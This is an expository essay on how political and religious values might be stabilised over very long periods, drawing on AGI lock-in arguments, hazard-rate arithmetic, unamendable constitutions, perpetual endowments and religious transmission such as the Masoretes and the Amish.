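# How political and religious values could be stabilised over very long periods, and the ethics of doing so

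## What it means to stabilise a society's values, and why they change

*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a hypothetical community of people who live as software in a virtual environment. Whoever set up the environment could program it to return to an earlier saved state, including its inhabitants, if new rulers came to power or a different religion became dominant.

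Stabilising a society's values over very long periods is an extreme version of an old ambition. Founders of states, churches and dynasties have tried to make their chosen order outlast them by writing laws that nobody may amend, schooling children in a creed and killing dissenters. A few creeds have lasted for millennia, but very few regimes have lasted more than a few centuries, and even the longest-lived creeds and regimes changed a good deal. Several writers now argue that advanced AI could make much greater stability possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the fullest case in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They focus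 on what people could do with the technology and spend little time on whether anyone would do it.

Stability of this kind need not be bad. Karnofsky finds the reset disturbing because it could make authoritarian rule last, but he adds that the same mechanism could permanently protect particular human rights. Finnveden et al. similarly argue that liberal democracy may not survive in the long run unless somebody makes it more stable.

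The people in Karnofsky's example are simulated persons, people who exist as software. Writers on the subject also call them digital people, uploads or ems. They are usually imagined as products of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to capture its structure, then building and running a computer model that thinks and acts as the person would have. Other simulated persons might have no biological original. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In his *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky calls the technology hypothetical but, he believes, realistic, and he assumes for the sake of argument that simulated people would be conscious and ought to have human rights. They would not have to age, and anyone with access to the files could copy them, speed them up or store them. This would give great power to the controller, meaning whoever runs the computers they live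 on.

### Texts, practices, rulers and beliefs

"Stabilising values" can mean several things, and a society can succeed at one of them while failing at the others. A text is the easiest thing to preserve. Scribes and printers can keep a scripture the same to the letter for two thousand years. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that the Bible's writers recorded too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies raise.

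A practice can persist whether or not a text supports it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its isolation, until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the Japanese government decided to rearm.

A ruling group can stay in power while its practices change. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, but after Mao Zedong's death Deng Xiaoping began to move the country towards a market economy, which Mao would hardly have seen as fulfilling his programme. Beliefs can also fade while everything else stays the same. On one account of the Soviet Union's last decades, party members went on running the system after they had stopped believing in it.

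Most of the recent literature is about values in this last sense, with the refinement that a set of values can contain instructions for its own revision. A country might fix only the rule that voters decide, or that a law must survive public argument. Nobody could then say what its laws will be in a thousand years, but that rule would be very stable. Change through such an approved process is different from value drift, which is a change in the aims of a person, an AI system or an institution that its founders would not have endorsed.

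### Three accounts of lock-in

Writers usually call success in stabilising a society's values "lock-in", but they disagree about what the term means. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research group Forethought, contains an example that can be used to test the definitions. In the example, Stalin is able to copy his mind into software in the 1950s, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks the regime could then have lasted indefinitely if no outsiders had interfered.

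Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted by Finnveden et al., describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This definition gives no single answer for the many Stalins, because their subjects can change nothing, while the Stalins could change whatever they liked tomorrow but never want to. The answer depends on whose abilities count, which is even harder to settle if somebody has designed the people in power to dislike certain changes.

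Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore define lock-in by predictability rather than ability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are the ones an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating the weather and the exact DNA of future people as chance. Before the copying, this observer would have thought many futures possible for the Soviet Union. Once the copies hold every post that matters, Stalin rules in nearly all of the remaining futures, so the identity of the ruler is locked in. Farm policy may not be locked in, because if the copies often change their minds about collective farms, the observer can't predict what they will decide in the year 3000.

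Oddly, the definition counts human extinction as a lock-in. It would also count many independent groups leaving for space in different directions, if nobody could ever coordinate all of them again. The paper also acknowledges that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to make one's current best guess permanent from the settled views of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to changing its mind, but probably never will.

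MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, but he finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. He prefers "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good one should expect the distant future to be. The Stalin regime meets all three conditions, and might still meet them if the copies liberalised after a thousand years, provided that their rule had a lasting effect on what came next. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after someone builds superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. Even if the winner's form of government later changed beyond recognition, the result could still matter for the very long run.

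The last two accounts differ little. MacAskill says that lock-in on the 2023 definition is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary. The 2023 definition seems more useful for judging particular mechanisms, since one can ask which feature of society a mechanism fixes and how far it narrows the range of outcomes. MacAskill's account includes a judgement about better and worse futures, on which a regime's founders and its victims would disagree.

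### What any mechanism needs

Whatever method a group uses to keep its values stable, it needs four things: a record of the values, an interpreter to apply the record to cases its makers did not foresee, an enforcer to make people comply with the interpretation, and protection from disruptions such as invasion or a failed harvest. The United States, for example, has a written constitution, a Supreme Court to interpret it, officials and police to enforce it, and an army to defend the system.

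These parts can fail separately. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" still had its doctrine and its enforcers when foreign armies ended it after 12 years, but it lacked protection. In sixteenth-century England, the interpreter changed. Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Elizabeth had inherited the crown's powers of enforcement more or less intact, but she used them to impose Protestantism instead.

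As long as people fill the posts, interpretation and enforcement are the weak points, because people die and have wants of their own, such as survival and status. The case for AI-based institutions rests largely on replacing these people with AI, which depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors say that nobody has solved alignment yet. They are less confident about this part of their argument than about storing values and defending an institution that already dominates its world.

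### Why past orders changed

Foreign intervention is the most visible cause of change. The Aztec empire had lasted for about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies overthrew it. Outsiders can also unsettle a society without fighting it, as the American fleet did in Japan. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in non-totalitarian countries were so obviously richer and happier. Neither intervention nor such comparisons would be possible if a single government ruled the world. *AGI and Lock-in* considers this a real possibility because world government has been technically feasible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. This seems right, but it gives no positive reason to expect a world government. In his later post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky argues that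 competition between societies is the cause of change that technology looks least likely to remove, because advanced societies could keep attacking one another.

New technology changes values more slowly. Agriculture led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented everything important that can be invented. It might matter much less before then if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could let a weaker rival overtake it.

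A regime faces two forms of rebellion, which call for different defences. Sometimes the army or security services stage a coup, or stand aside when they could have stopped one. A regime could prevent this by replacing soldiers with machines that reliably obey it. In other cases, the population defeats a state whose supporters stay loyal. The regime needs an overwhelming advantage in force to prevent that, whether people or machines wield it.

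Generational turnover changes a society's values even when nobody rebels. Parents do not pass on their values exactly, and after enough generations a society can consist entirely of people who never agreed to its founding ideas. Max Planck suggested that science advances mostly because older scientists die and better-informed ones replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress happens the same way. The evidence on Planck's idea is mixed. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who has worked on the effects of longer lives, notes that some scientific revolutions spread through a field without any change in who worked in it. If he is right, a society of people who never died would change more slowly, but it would not necessarily stop changing.

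Karnofsky adds three causes of change. Natural events such as changes in climate upset societies. Rulers have never been able to watch or control more than a fraction of what goes on in their territory. And most modern governments do not want to keep society as it is, since they answer to voters who expect their lives to improve. Technology would affect this last cause only indirectly. If it left governments with less to improve, Karnofsky suggests, they might become more willing to preserve what they have.

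Finnveden and his co-authors conclude from this list that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability, because each of the causes could disappear. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but is certain to settle in the end. The comparison shows that unpredictable change can stop. However, we know why a roulette ball comes to rest, whereas the argument about societies depends on having found everything that keeps their values changing, and Finnveden and his co-authors say they did not mean their list to be exhaustive.

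### Does it matter that rulers die?

Of these causes, writers have argued most concretely about succession. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In highlights from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that internal killing in the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan puts the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%, according to the podcast interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

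The timing fits Caplan's view, but the sample is only two countries, and neither death ended the regime. The Soviet party held power for 38 years after Stalin, and the Chinese party is still in power. The Soviet Union also had other problems. A reader replying to Caplan on Econlib (2010) objected that corruption had severely undermined the Soviet economy, and doubted that more killing could have saved it. In his history of the struggles that followed Stalin and Mao, discussed in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Joseph Torigian argues that the contenders were not offering competing policy platforms. If he is right, a leader's death does make change possible, but the direction of the change depends a good deal on who happens to win.

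Sandberg tried to estimate how much ageing shortens the rule of authoritarian leaders. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he describes fitting a Cox proportional hazards model to databases that score political leaders on how authoritarian they were. This standard statistical method estimates how a factor, here age, changes the chance of an event, here loss of power, at any given moment. The model suggested that if authoritarian leaders did not age, they would rule for four more years on average, on top of an average of "something like 12 years or more". A new dictator is at high risk of losing power because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them and later creeps up again, in part because he is getting old. But relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most are brought down by the people around them.

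Four years is a small effect, and the estimate is poorly documented. Finnveden and his co-authors still described the results as forthcoming in October 2023, and Sandberg does not appear to have published a paper on them since. Outsiders therefore cannot check whom he counted as a dictator or how wide the margin of error is. The historical data may also understate the effect. According to Nyrup's conference paper *The Case Against Eternal Life*, the average age of dictators rose from 55 in 1950 to 65 now, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Older rulers are closer to dying in office, so ageing may matter more for today's dictators than for most of those in the data.

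Even taken at face value, Sandberg's figure does not refute Caplan, because it measures how long individuals stay in office, while Caplan is concerned with changes in a regime's aims. A coup that replaces one general with another ends a tenure but may leave those aims unchanged. They may shift a great deal when an old leader dies in a settled one-party state, even though the regime survives. An average is also a poor guide to rare cases. Lock-in would need only one ruler who disposed of his rivals and then did not die, and Sandberg's own curve shows the risk of losing office falling for those who survive the early years. These points do not support the 80% figure, which is one economist's guess about one man. A ruler's death may often trigger a change whose causes had been building up for years, as in Spain, where the economy modernised under Franco but democracy came only after he died.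 An ageless Franco would have delayed that reform, but it is hard to say for how long.

### How small the yearly risk has to be

Suppose that an institution has the same chance *h* of ending every year. Its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and its median life is the *t* at which this equals one half, so a median life of *t* years implies *h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*t*). The median life usually given for national constitutions is 19 years, which makes *h* about 3.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving even one thousand years is about 1 in 7 quadrillion. An even chance of lasting a million years requires an *h* of about 0.00007% a year, roughly 50,000 times lower.

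Partial remedies therefore achieve little. If abolishing ageing let Sandberg's dictators rule for 16 years on average instead of 12, the yearly risk of their rule ending would fall from roughly 8.3% to 6.3%, or by about a quarter. If founders eliminated 99% of the risk to an institution with a median life of 19 years, its median life would rise to about 1,900 years. Small risks also add up. A regime that had dealt with old age, foreign enemies and rebellion, but overlooked one danger with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending it each year, would have a median life of about 7,000 years.

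The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of constant risk, because institutions that survive may become safer, as Sandberg's dictators do for a time. If an institution of any age had an even chance of surviving to twice that age, one that had reached 19 years would have a chance of about 1 in 50,000 of reaching a million. Under a constant annual risk of 3.6%, the same chance would be a decimal point followed by more than 15,000 zeros. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether age really makes institutions safer or the survivors were merely lucky.

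No historical record could show that an institution is likely to last a million years. Even if a thousand institutions had each run for a thousand years without a failure, we could say with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk of failure was below about 0.0003%. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a risk about a quarter of that. Confidence therefore has to come from an argument about how the institution works, and much of the uncertainty is about whether that argument is right. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this by separating how stable an institution is from how sure we are of its stability. Someone who gives an institution an even chance of surviving might believe that it runs a small, steady risk, or that its design either works almost perfectly or has a flaw that will soon destroy it, without knowing which. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability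 for millions of years on Earth, since a society could last that long by stagnating completely. They think it more likely than not that a trillion-year society is possible if no alien civilisation interferes, but admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift.

The same arithmetic can also make stability likely. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, then given enough time it will almost certainly enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance passes one half within 700 years. Karnofsky argues informally that societies opposed to lock-in keep getting new chances to change their minds, whereas a few years under a government that favours it might be enough to bring it about. The conclusion depends on the yearly chance not falling too quickly. If it began at 0.1% and halved every century, perhaps because people learned to guard against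 lock-in, the total chance over all future time would be only about 18%.

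## Constitutions and endowments that forbid their own change

Founders who want their choices to last usually begin by writing them into law. The basic legal method is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or formally unchangeable. Israel has no single written constitution, and its parliament can pass a Basic Law by the same simple majority as any other law, although *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* notes that some Basic Laws need a larger majority to change. The US Constitution is much harder to amend. Under Article V, two-thirds of both houses of Congress must normally propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states must ratify it.

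An unamendable clause tries to prevent change even when a supermajority wants it. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) reports that such clauses appeared in 17% of the world's constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those enacted from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those enacted from 1989 to 2013. In one early case, the French National Assembly made its constitution of 1791 unamendable for ten years, but eleven months later insurgents stormed the royal palace and brought down the monarchy it had set up.

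An unamendable clause works only if somebody can refuse to recognise an amendment that breaks it. Courts can do this in several countries, including India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil. India's constitution has no unamendable clause, but in the *Kesavananda* case of 1973 the Supreme Court held that parliament could not use its amending power to destroy the constitution's "basic structure".

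Judges, in turn, depend on others to obey their rulings. In May 2009, Niger's Constitutional Court relied on an unamendable term limit to declare a planned referendum unconstitutional (Landau, Dixon and Roznai 2019, *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution*). The referendum would have kept President Mamadou Tandja in office for three more years. Tandja dissolved the court and held the vote anyway, and soldiers removed him about six months later.

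Roznai, a constitutional lawyer, explains how part of a constitution could be unconstitutional by distinguishing two powers. The people exercise a primary power when they make a constitution, and they delegate a secondary, limited power of amendment to parliament or some other body. This body resembles a trustee, who has to keep to the terms of the trust. Kemal Gözler, another constitutional scholar, objects that no part of a constitution outranks any other part, because none derives its validity from another.

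If Roznai is right, unamendable clauses are weaker than they look, because they bind only the trustee and not the people, who can always adopt a new constitution. It is also rarely obvious who speaks for the people. In Venezuela in 1999, Hugo Chávez replaced the constitution through an elected assembly that the old text did not provide for.

Most unamendable clauses have a simpler defect, which is that they do not forbid their own amendment. Portugal's constitution of 1976 included collective ownership of the means of production in its list of unamendable principles. In 1989 parliament removed that principle from the list. Roznai regards this as a fraud on the constitution, and thinks courts should read every unamendable clause as protecting itself. But nobody asked the Portuguese court to review the change. A drafter could close the loophole by making the clause itself unamendable, although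 somebody would still have to enforce it.

### Germany, the United States and Iran

Article 79 of the German Basic Law allows two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament to amend most of the text. Its third paragraph rules out amendments that affect the division of the country into federal states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters, writing in 1948 and 1949, considered the Basic Law provisional. Under Article 146, it ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Germany reunified in 1990 without replacing the Basic Law, but kept Article 146 in amended form.

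German lawyers disagree about whether Article 146 offers a complete way round Article 79(3). In 1951 the Federal Constitutional Court approvingly quoted the view that some principles are so elementary that they bind even a constitution's makers. The court left the question open in its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty. A majority that wanted to abandon democracy would therefore have an arguably legal route, though it would have to announce that it was replacing the constitution.

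Article V of the US Constitution also contains two unamendable rules. One protected the import of slaves until 1808. It held for its full term, and Congress banned such imports from the first day it could. The other, still in force, prevents any amendment from taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Nothing in it forbids amending the rule itself, so the Portuguese manoeuvre might work there as well.

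Article 177 of Iran's constitution forbids any change to the Islamic character of the political system, the requirement that all laws be based on Islamic criteria, the leadership of a religious jurist, the official religion or the democratic character of the government. Any other amendment must begin with an order from the Supreme Leader, who also appoints half of the Guardian Council, the body that interprets the constitution. These rules give much of the control over constitutional change to people whose own positions depend on the existing order.

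However, Article 177, which makes the leadership permanent, was added only in a 1989 revision, ten years after the revolution. The same revision dropped the requirement that the Leader be a *marja*, one of the most senior Shia clerics. Ali Khamenei, whom the Assembly of Experts had just chosen as Leader, did not hold that rank. If the article had existed a few years earlier, somebody would have had to decide whether it allowed this change, and they would have had strong reasons to say yes.

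### The Corwin Amendment

In early 1861, as southern states were leaving the Union, Congress tried to reassure them by putting slavery beyond the reach of future amendments. Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio introduced a text that would have barred any amendment giving Congress power to "abolish or interfere" with a state's "domestic institutions", including slavery. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020), the House approved it by 133 votes to 65. The Senate vote was 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds it needed. President James Buchanan signed it, although presidents have no role in amendments. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making the protection "express and irrevocable", and sent it to the states.

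By that summer 11 states had seceded. Only a handful of others ratified the amendment, and accounts differ on which. The National Archives counts Ohio and Maryland, treats a vote by an Illinois convention as invalid, and has found no documents confirming reported votes in Kentucky and Rhode Island. In December 1865 enough states ratified an amendment abolishing slavery instead. Congress had set no deadline for ratifying Corwin's amendment, so in theory the states could still adopt it. Rhode Island withdrew its ratification in June 2026.

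The amendment failed as a bargain. It covered slavery only within existing states, while much of the quarrel was over the western territories, and seven states had already left when Congress passed it. Nobody can know how it would have fared as law. Read literally, it would have made the abolition amendment of 1865 invalid. Roznai disagrees. He argues that a body with delegated powers cannot use them to limit itself, so a later amendment could have repealed Corwin's. In any case, it is hard to believe that the Congress of 1865 would have let the clause stop it just after the Union had won a war against the slave states. The clause might have mattered more if the South had accepted the bargain and there had been no war, because opponents of slavery would then have faced one more obstacle, perhaps for decades.

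### The Honduran ban on re-election

Article 239 of Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single four-year term, and Article 374 made that limit unamendable. Anyone who proposed changing it would lose their office and be barred from public posts for ten years. The penal code added five to ten years in prison for promoting re-election (Marsteintredet 2015, *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*).

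In 2009 these defences seemed to hold. President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents argued that he wanted a second term, although he never admitted this. Soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica, and Congress declared that he had lost his office under Article 239. The law professor David Landau advised the Honduran truth commission on these events. In *Honduras*, Landau (2015) reports that he and two colleagues concluded that Zelaya had broken the constitution by pressing ahead with the vote, and that the army and Congress had broken it by removing him.

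Three years later Congress, on the initiative of the ruling National Party, removed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, though it had no legal power to do so at the time. Then a former president and 15 legislators from the same party asked the chamber to strike down the ban on re-election. On 22 April 2015 the judges annulled the penal provision and declared the term limit and its protections inapplicable. The first vote was 5–0, but one judge from an opposition party reversed his vote later that day, according to Fox News' *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban*.

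The judges argued that the ban violated freedom of speech and the right to take part in politics, which Honduras had promised to respect in human rights treaties. They also held that the ban had once been reasonable but that Honduran democracy was now stable enough to do without it. Landau finds the reasoning strikingly weak. Courts elsewhere had struck down amendments to protect an original constitution, whereas the Honduran judges were setting aside part of the original constitution itself. This criticism seems fair. The argument that conditions had changed is a particular problem for anyone who wants to make a rule permanent, because conditions always change eventually. Marsteintredet concludes that an unamendable clause is as amendable as any other if judges can find that it conflicts with rights or that the reasons for it no longer apply.

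President Juan Orlando Hernández stood again in 2017 and won a second term, although the text of the constitution still banned re-election. In 2026, when a congresswoman claimed that the constitution permits one re-election, La Prensa's *El artículo 239 de la Constitución prohíbe la reelección presidencial* rated the claim false, noting that the ban and the clause making it unamendable both remain, word for word.

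### How long constitutions last

Corwin and Honduras are only two cases, and both are failures. For *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton collected data on national constitutions since 1789. They used survival analysis, as Sandberg did for dictators, to see which features go with a higher risk of death, meaning replacement or suspension.

The median life of 19 years comes from their data. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an earlier abstract from the same project, gives a mean of 17 years. A few very old constitutions would normally pull the mean above the median, so the two figures probably differ in how they count constitutions still in force. The data predate the Arab uprisings of 2011 and the constitutions that followed, including Egypt's in 2012, which the army suspended after about six months.

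Wars and other crises raise the risk that a constitution will end, and Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, regard ambitious executives as a principal threat. Constitutions tend to last longer when many groups take part in adopting them, the text is detailed, and amendment is fairly easy. They explain the role of easy amendment by describing a constitution as a bargain that stops suiting some of the parties when circumstances change. Those parties amend it if they can do so easily, but may replace it altogether if amendment is too difficult.

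Norway has the second-oldest national constitution still in force, dating from 1814. Ginsburg and Melton's study, described in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), counts 316 amendments to it in 67 different years. Norway's foreign ministry pays for the programme that published the study. Ginsburg and Melton consider the older US Constitution an outlier because it lacks all three features. It has also become more rigid in practice. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend* counts 15 amendments in the first third of its life, seven in the second and five in the third.

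The link between flexibility and long life may not be entirely causal, since a peaceful country probably finds it easier both to keep a constitution and to amend it by agreement. Even a causal link would be bad news for most founders who want to preserve particular values, because flexible constitutions last by having their contents changed. Norway's constitution of 1814 barred Jews from the kingdom and made Lutheranism the state religion. Parliament dropped the first rule in 1851 and the second in 2012. The finding is more encouraging for founders who mainly want procedures such as elections and public argument to last, and who will accept whatever laws result.

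### Perpetual endowments

Founders can also try to make their property serve a purpose for ever. In the Islamic world they did this through the waqf. A man or woman dedicated land or buildings to a stated purpose, such as a mosque, a school or a fountain, and named a caretaker, supervised by a judge, to follow the instructions in the deed. Hürrem Sultan, the wife of Suleiman the Magnificent, endowed a soup kitchen in Jerusalem this way in 1552, and it still serves food.

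The economist Timur Kuran argues that people founded waqfs partly to protect their wealth. Rulers often seized private property, but they were more hesitant to seize a waqf because Muslims regarded it as sacred. Few constitutions can offer this kind of protection, but it was far from complete. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took over many waqfs, though his son later gave many of them back.

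Waqfs were also rigid. Unless the deed allowed changes, the caretaker was supposed to carry out its instructions even if the town no longer needed what the founder had paid for. Kuran thinks that this kept a large share of the region's wealth in outdated uses, and helps to explain why the Middle East fell behind western Europe, where corporations could rewrite their own rules. People got round some deeds by persuading judges, sometimes with bribes, to approve exchanges of endowed property or generous readings of what the founder would have wanted. Modern states then went much further than Mehmed. The Ottoman government began to put waqfs under a central ministry in 1826, and in 1952 Egypt abolished those that benefited founders' families.

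English judges were more suspicious of perpetual control, at least where the beneficiaries were private, and from the seventeenth century they developed the rule against perpetuities. In its classic form, the rule voids any interest in property that might first take effect more than 21 years after the death of the last relevant person alive when the founder made the gift. A landowner could therefore control who inherited his estate for his living children's lifetimes and 21 years more, but not for ever. England now uses a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts. Some American states, including South Dakota, have abolished the rule, so rich families can set up trusts there with no end date.

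A charitable trust, by contrast, can last for ever under English and American law, but courts can redirect the money if the founder's purpose fails. Lawyers call this power *cy-près*, from the old French for "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to build public feeling against slavery. By the time the highest court of Massachusetts decided the case in 1867, slavery was illegal, so the judges directed the money to the education of freed slaves. They refused to enforce his bequest for women's rights because they did not consider campaigning to change the law charitable.

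Courts do not redirect an endowment just because they think the money could be better spent. In 1986 a Californian judge refused to let the San Francisco Foundation spend Beryl Buck's bequest outside Marin County, one of the state's richest counties, even though the fund had grown to many times its original value. Founders' wishes can also prevail for a long time and then give way to public values. Stephen Girard's will of 1830 provided for a school in Philadelphia for poor white orphan boys. The school admitted only white pupils for 120 years, until federal courts made it admit black pupils in 1968.

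### What law leaves to living people

Law reliably supplies only the record, one of the four things that any mechanism for stability needs. Honduras, for example, recorded its term limit about as clearly as possible. Law can also create the post of interpreter and describe how to fill it, but founders still have little control over who will appoint later judges or what those judges will think. It can make a rule's enforcers liable to punishment, but the rule then depends on the people who are supposed to punish them. It offers almost no protection against foreign armies and revolutions, except when potential attackers respect it, as many Muslim rulers respected the waqf.

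The law still has some effect on what living people do. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from holding a referendum that would have let him run for a third consecutive term, and he left office. Roznai points out that even a clause that parliament can remove forces a public debate first, and may make politicians hesitate. These effects can protect a rule for decades, as long as enough judges, officials and voters want to keep it. A founder who wants a rule to last for a thousand years would also need a way to ensure that their successors want to keep it.

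## How religions carry belief and practice across generations

Some religious communities have come closer to stabilising values over very long periods than any lawmaker has. Jews and Hindus still recite texts composed long before any present-day state existed, and many teach their children to do the same. Religions usually use several methods of transmission at once, so it is hard to tell which contributes most. Much of the evidence comes from religions that survived, and others may have used the same methods and died out.

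### Copying a text

The Hebrew Bible shows how accurate copying can be. Between roughly the seventh and tenth centuries CE, Jewish scholars called Masoretes added signs for vowels and chanting to a text written almost entirely in consonants. In the margins they noted unusual spellings and how often particular forms occurred, and at the ends of books they recorded the number of verses. Later scribes could repeat the counts to check for omissions. Scribes were copying the text carefully long before the Masoretes. In 2015 researchers used X-ray scans to read a burnt scroll of Leviticus from En-Gedi, near the Dead Sea, which probably dates from the fourth century CE or earlier. The consonants they could read match the medieval text exactly.

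These checks preserve whichever version the scribes start from. The Dead Sea Scrolls include fragments of two editions of Jeremiah, one much shorter than the other. Careful copying kept the text stable only after Jewish scribes had settled on one edition.

Brahmins preserved the Rigveda, a collection of hymns from about 1500 to 1000 BCE, mainly by memory. Students learn the words in several patterns. In *ghana*, a reciter takes the first three words in the order 1-2, 2-1, 1-2-3, 3-2-1, 1-2-3, then starts again from the second. Dropping or swapping a word breaks the pattern, and people who know the passage in other patterns can correct the mistake. But UNESCO counts only 13 surviving branches of Vedic recitation out of more than a thousand. A branch could be passed on extremely accurately and still end when nobody wanted to learn it.

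Neither method by itself preserves the meaning of the words or the practices they describe. A whole book of the Rigveda is about soma, a plant whose juice priests pressed and drank, but scholars disagree about which plant it was. The Torah prescribes animal sacrifices in detail, but Jews largely stopped offering them after the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, and rabbis taught that prayer could take their place. The rabbis of the Talmud read "an eye for an eye" as a rule about paying compensation, without changing the verse's wording.

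### An authority that rules on meaning

In 1546 the Roman Catholic Church's Council of Trent forbade anyone to interpret scripture against the meaning held by the Church. The pope and bishops, whose teaching authority Catholics call the magisterium, can rule on a disputed meaning and discipline a priest who rejects the ruling.

A church can keep the wording of a doctrine while changing how it is interpreted, as the case of Leonard Feeney, a Jesuit in Boston, shows. The Catholic Church had long taught that there is no salvation outside it. In 1442 the Council of Florence declared that pagans, Jews, heretics and schismatics would go to eternal fire unless they joined the Church before they died. Feeney preached this more or less literally in the 1940s. The Holy Office, the Vatican department then responsible for doctrine, replied in 1949 that the old formula was infallible, but that an implicit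 desire to belong to the Church could be enough. Rome excommunicated Feeney in 1953, officially for disobedience, after he refused to go there and explain himself.

Feeney's reading was probably nearer to what the bishops of 1442 meant, although earlier theologians had already made some allowance for people who did not know the gospel. An authority of this kind is good at keeping a very large community agreed on one reading. But the reading can change, and the authority may then punish people who keep to the old one.

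### Raising children apart

The Amish began as a breakaway group of Swiss and Alsatian Anabaptists in 1693. They baptise only people old enough to choose, so each child of Amish parents has to decide, usually at around 20, whether to join the church. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that at least 85% of these children join, and that the total Amish population, including children, is over 400,000. Amish children speak a German dialect at home and grow up without television. Most attend Amish schools and finish at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. Relatives may shun those who join the church and later leave it.

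Stricter Amish groups seem to keep more of their children. Charles Hurst and David McConnell reported that in the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, the strict Andy Weaver group retained about 97%, the mainstream Old Order 86% and the more permissive New Order about 60%. But parents choose how strict a group to belong to, so some of the difference could come from the parents rather than the rules. Europe has no Amish congregations left, perhaps partly because Amish families there lived more scattered among their neighbours. The last congregation merged with Mennonites in 1937.

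Even an 85% retention rate would not preserve a group for long by itself. If every couple had two children and 85% of them stayed, the group would shrink to about a fifth of its original size after ten generations. The Amish grow because couples have five or more children on average, so at the same retention rate each generation is about twice as large as the last.

Amish practices change over time. Most congregations review their rules twice a year, and many have accepted solar panels or tools driven by compressed air. In some of the largest settlements, most men no longer farm. The Amish practice of deciding together which technologies to allow has been more stable than the decisions themselves. They have been able to decide this way only because the surrounding state lets them.

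### What membership costs

Some anthropologists think that demanding ways of life, such as that of the Amish, help religions to last. *Why aren't we all Hutterites?* develops William Irons's theory that religious behaviour is a hard-to-fake sign of commitment. Somebody who only wanted the benefits of belonging would be unlikely to give up alcohol or sex, so a strict group should attract fewer free-riders. In a 2009 paper on costly displays, Joseph Henrich suggests that sacrifices could also help pass belief to the next generation. Children and converts are more likely to accept what somebody professes if they see that person do things that would make no sense for an unbeliever.

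In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested whether requiring sacrifices from members helped communes survive. They studied 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, 30 religious and 53 secular. Communes suit the question because their members share the results of everyone's labour, so a commune full of free-riders soon fails. Sosis and Bressler used historical records to count each commune's demands, such as giving up tobacco or private property, dressing plainly, or limiting contact with outsiders, and compared these counts with how long the communes lasted.

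The religious communes lasted much longer. In Sosis's earlier, larger study of 200 communes, 39% of the religious ones were still going after 20 years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. In the 2003 study, the religious communes made more than twice as many demands of their members on average, and those that demanded more tended to survive longer. Sosis and Bressler found no such link among the secular communes.

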